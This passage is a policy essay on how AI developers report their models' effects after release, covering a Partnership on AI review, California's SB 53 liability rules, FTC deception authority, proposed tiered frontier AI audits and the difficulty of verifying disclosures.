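Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 documents to see how 13 organizations report the effects of their models after release. The public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. The leading organizations had made moderate progress since 2025 in reporting incidents and policy violations, and the rest had made only limited progress.

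This review measures what companies publish, so it can't show how much they now share in private or whether private sharing is replacing publication. The laws are better evidence that it is, since California exempts its incident reports from public records requests and the European form goes to customers and officials. But little of this information was public before. SB 53 also now requires companies to publish intended uses and risk summaries, so both private and public disclosure have grown, at least on paper.

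Some information has to be shared confidentially because the public can't be given it. For example, nobody could check the hidden weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring from a public model card. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that transparency alone can't justify trust in the most capable systems, because many details are rightly secret and take an expert to interpret. They propose full reports for company boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and redacted ones for everyone else. Each report would state one of four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, the auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, which isn't yet feasible, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Several of the researchers work for organizations that carry out such assessments and so stand to gain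 from more of them, but their argument can be judged on its merits.

The two sides are mostly addressing different information. Brundage and colleagues have the better case on test questions, filter settings and the layout of a company's defenses, while Partnership on AI is more persuasive on how often harm occurs. A company could publish how many users reported dangerous medical advice last year, and how many of those reports it confirmed, without helping attackers. A developer that shares such a figure only with a regulator is usually protecting its reputation.

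### Liability for what a card claims

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own safety framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban doesn't cover the rest of the model card, so a developer that fabricated a mathematics score would not break this rule, though it might break others.

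The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broader authority because it polices unfair and deceptive business practices of every kind. A claim can be deceptive under the FTC's rules even if the company believed it, so good intentions offer less protection than they do under SB 53. A developer therefore has reason to check its model card before publishing, and the safest claims state their test conditions. For example, a company that has tested only its chat product has reason to limit its safety claim to that product rather than describe "the model" as safe.

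The same threat can make a developer say less. An investigator could check OpenAI's count of the forbidden pictures its filters caught, and could prove it wrong. A vague phrase like "robust, industry-leading safeguards" is hard to disprove, so a cautious lawyer will prefer it. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to summarize their results, but it doesn't say how detailed a summary must be.

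Disclosures are also hard to verify. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "enforcement gap" between the disclosures that laws require and the means of ensuring their accuracy. It shows that outsiders can't learn from questioning a model whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the company paid its data workers what it claimed. Complaints from the workers may be the only lead. Liability deters false statements only if someone is likely to discover them, so an audit requirement like Illinois's could improve accuracy more than a larger fine. SB 53's maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue.

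SpaceXAI and Anthropic have both corrected figures they had published. If the FTC or a state attorney general treated such corrections mainly as admissions of fault, developers would learn not to make them. Regulators would lose little by treating a prompt and prominent correction as evidence of good faith, since they could still pursue a company that had known the figure was wrong when it published the card.
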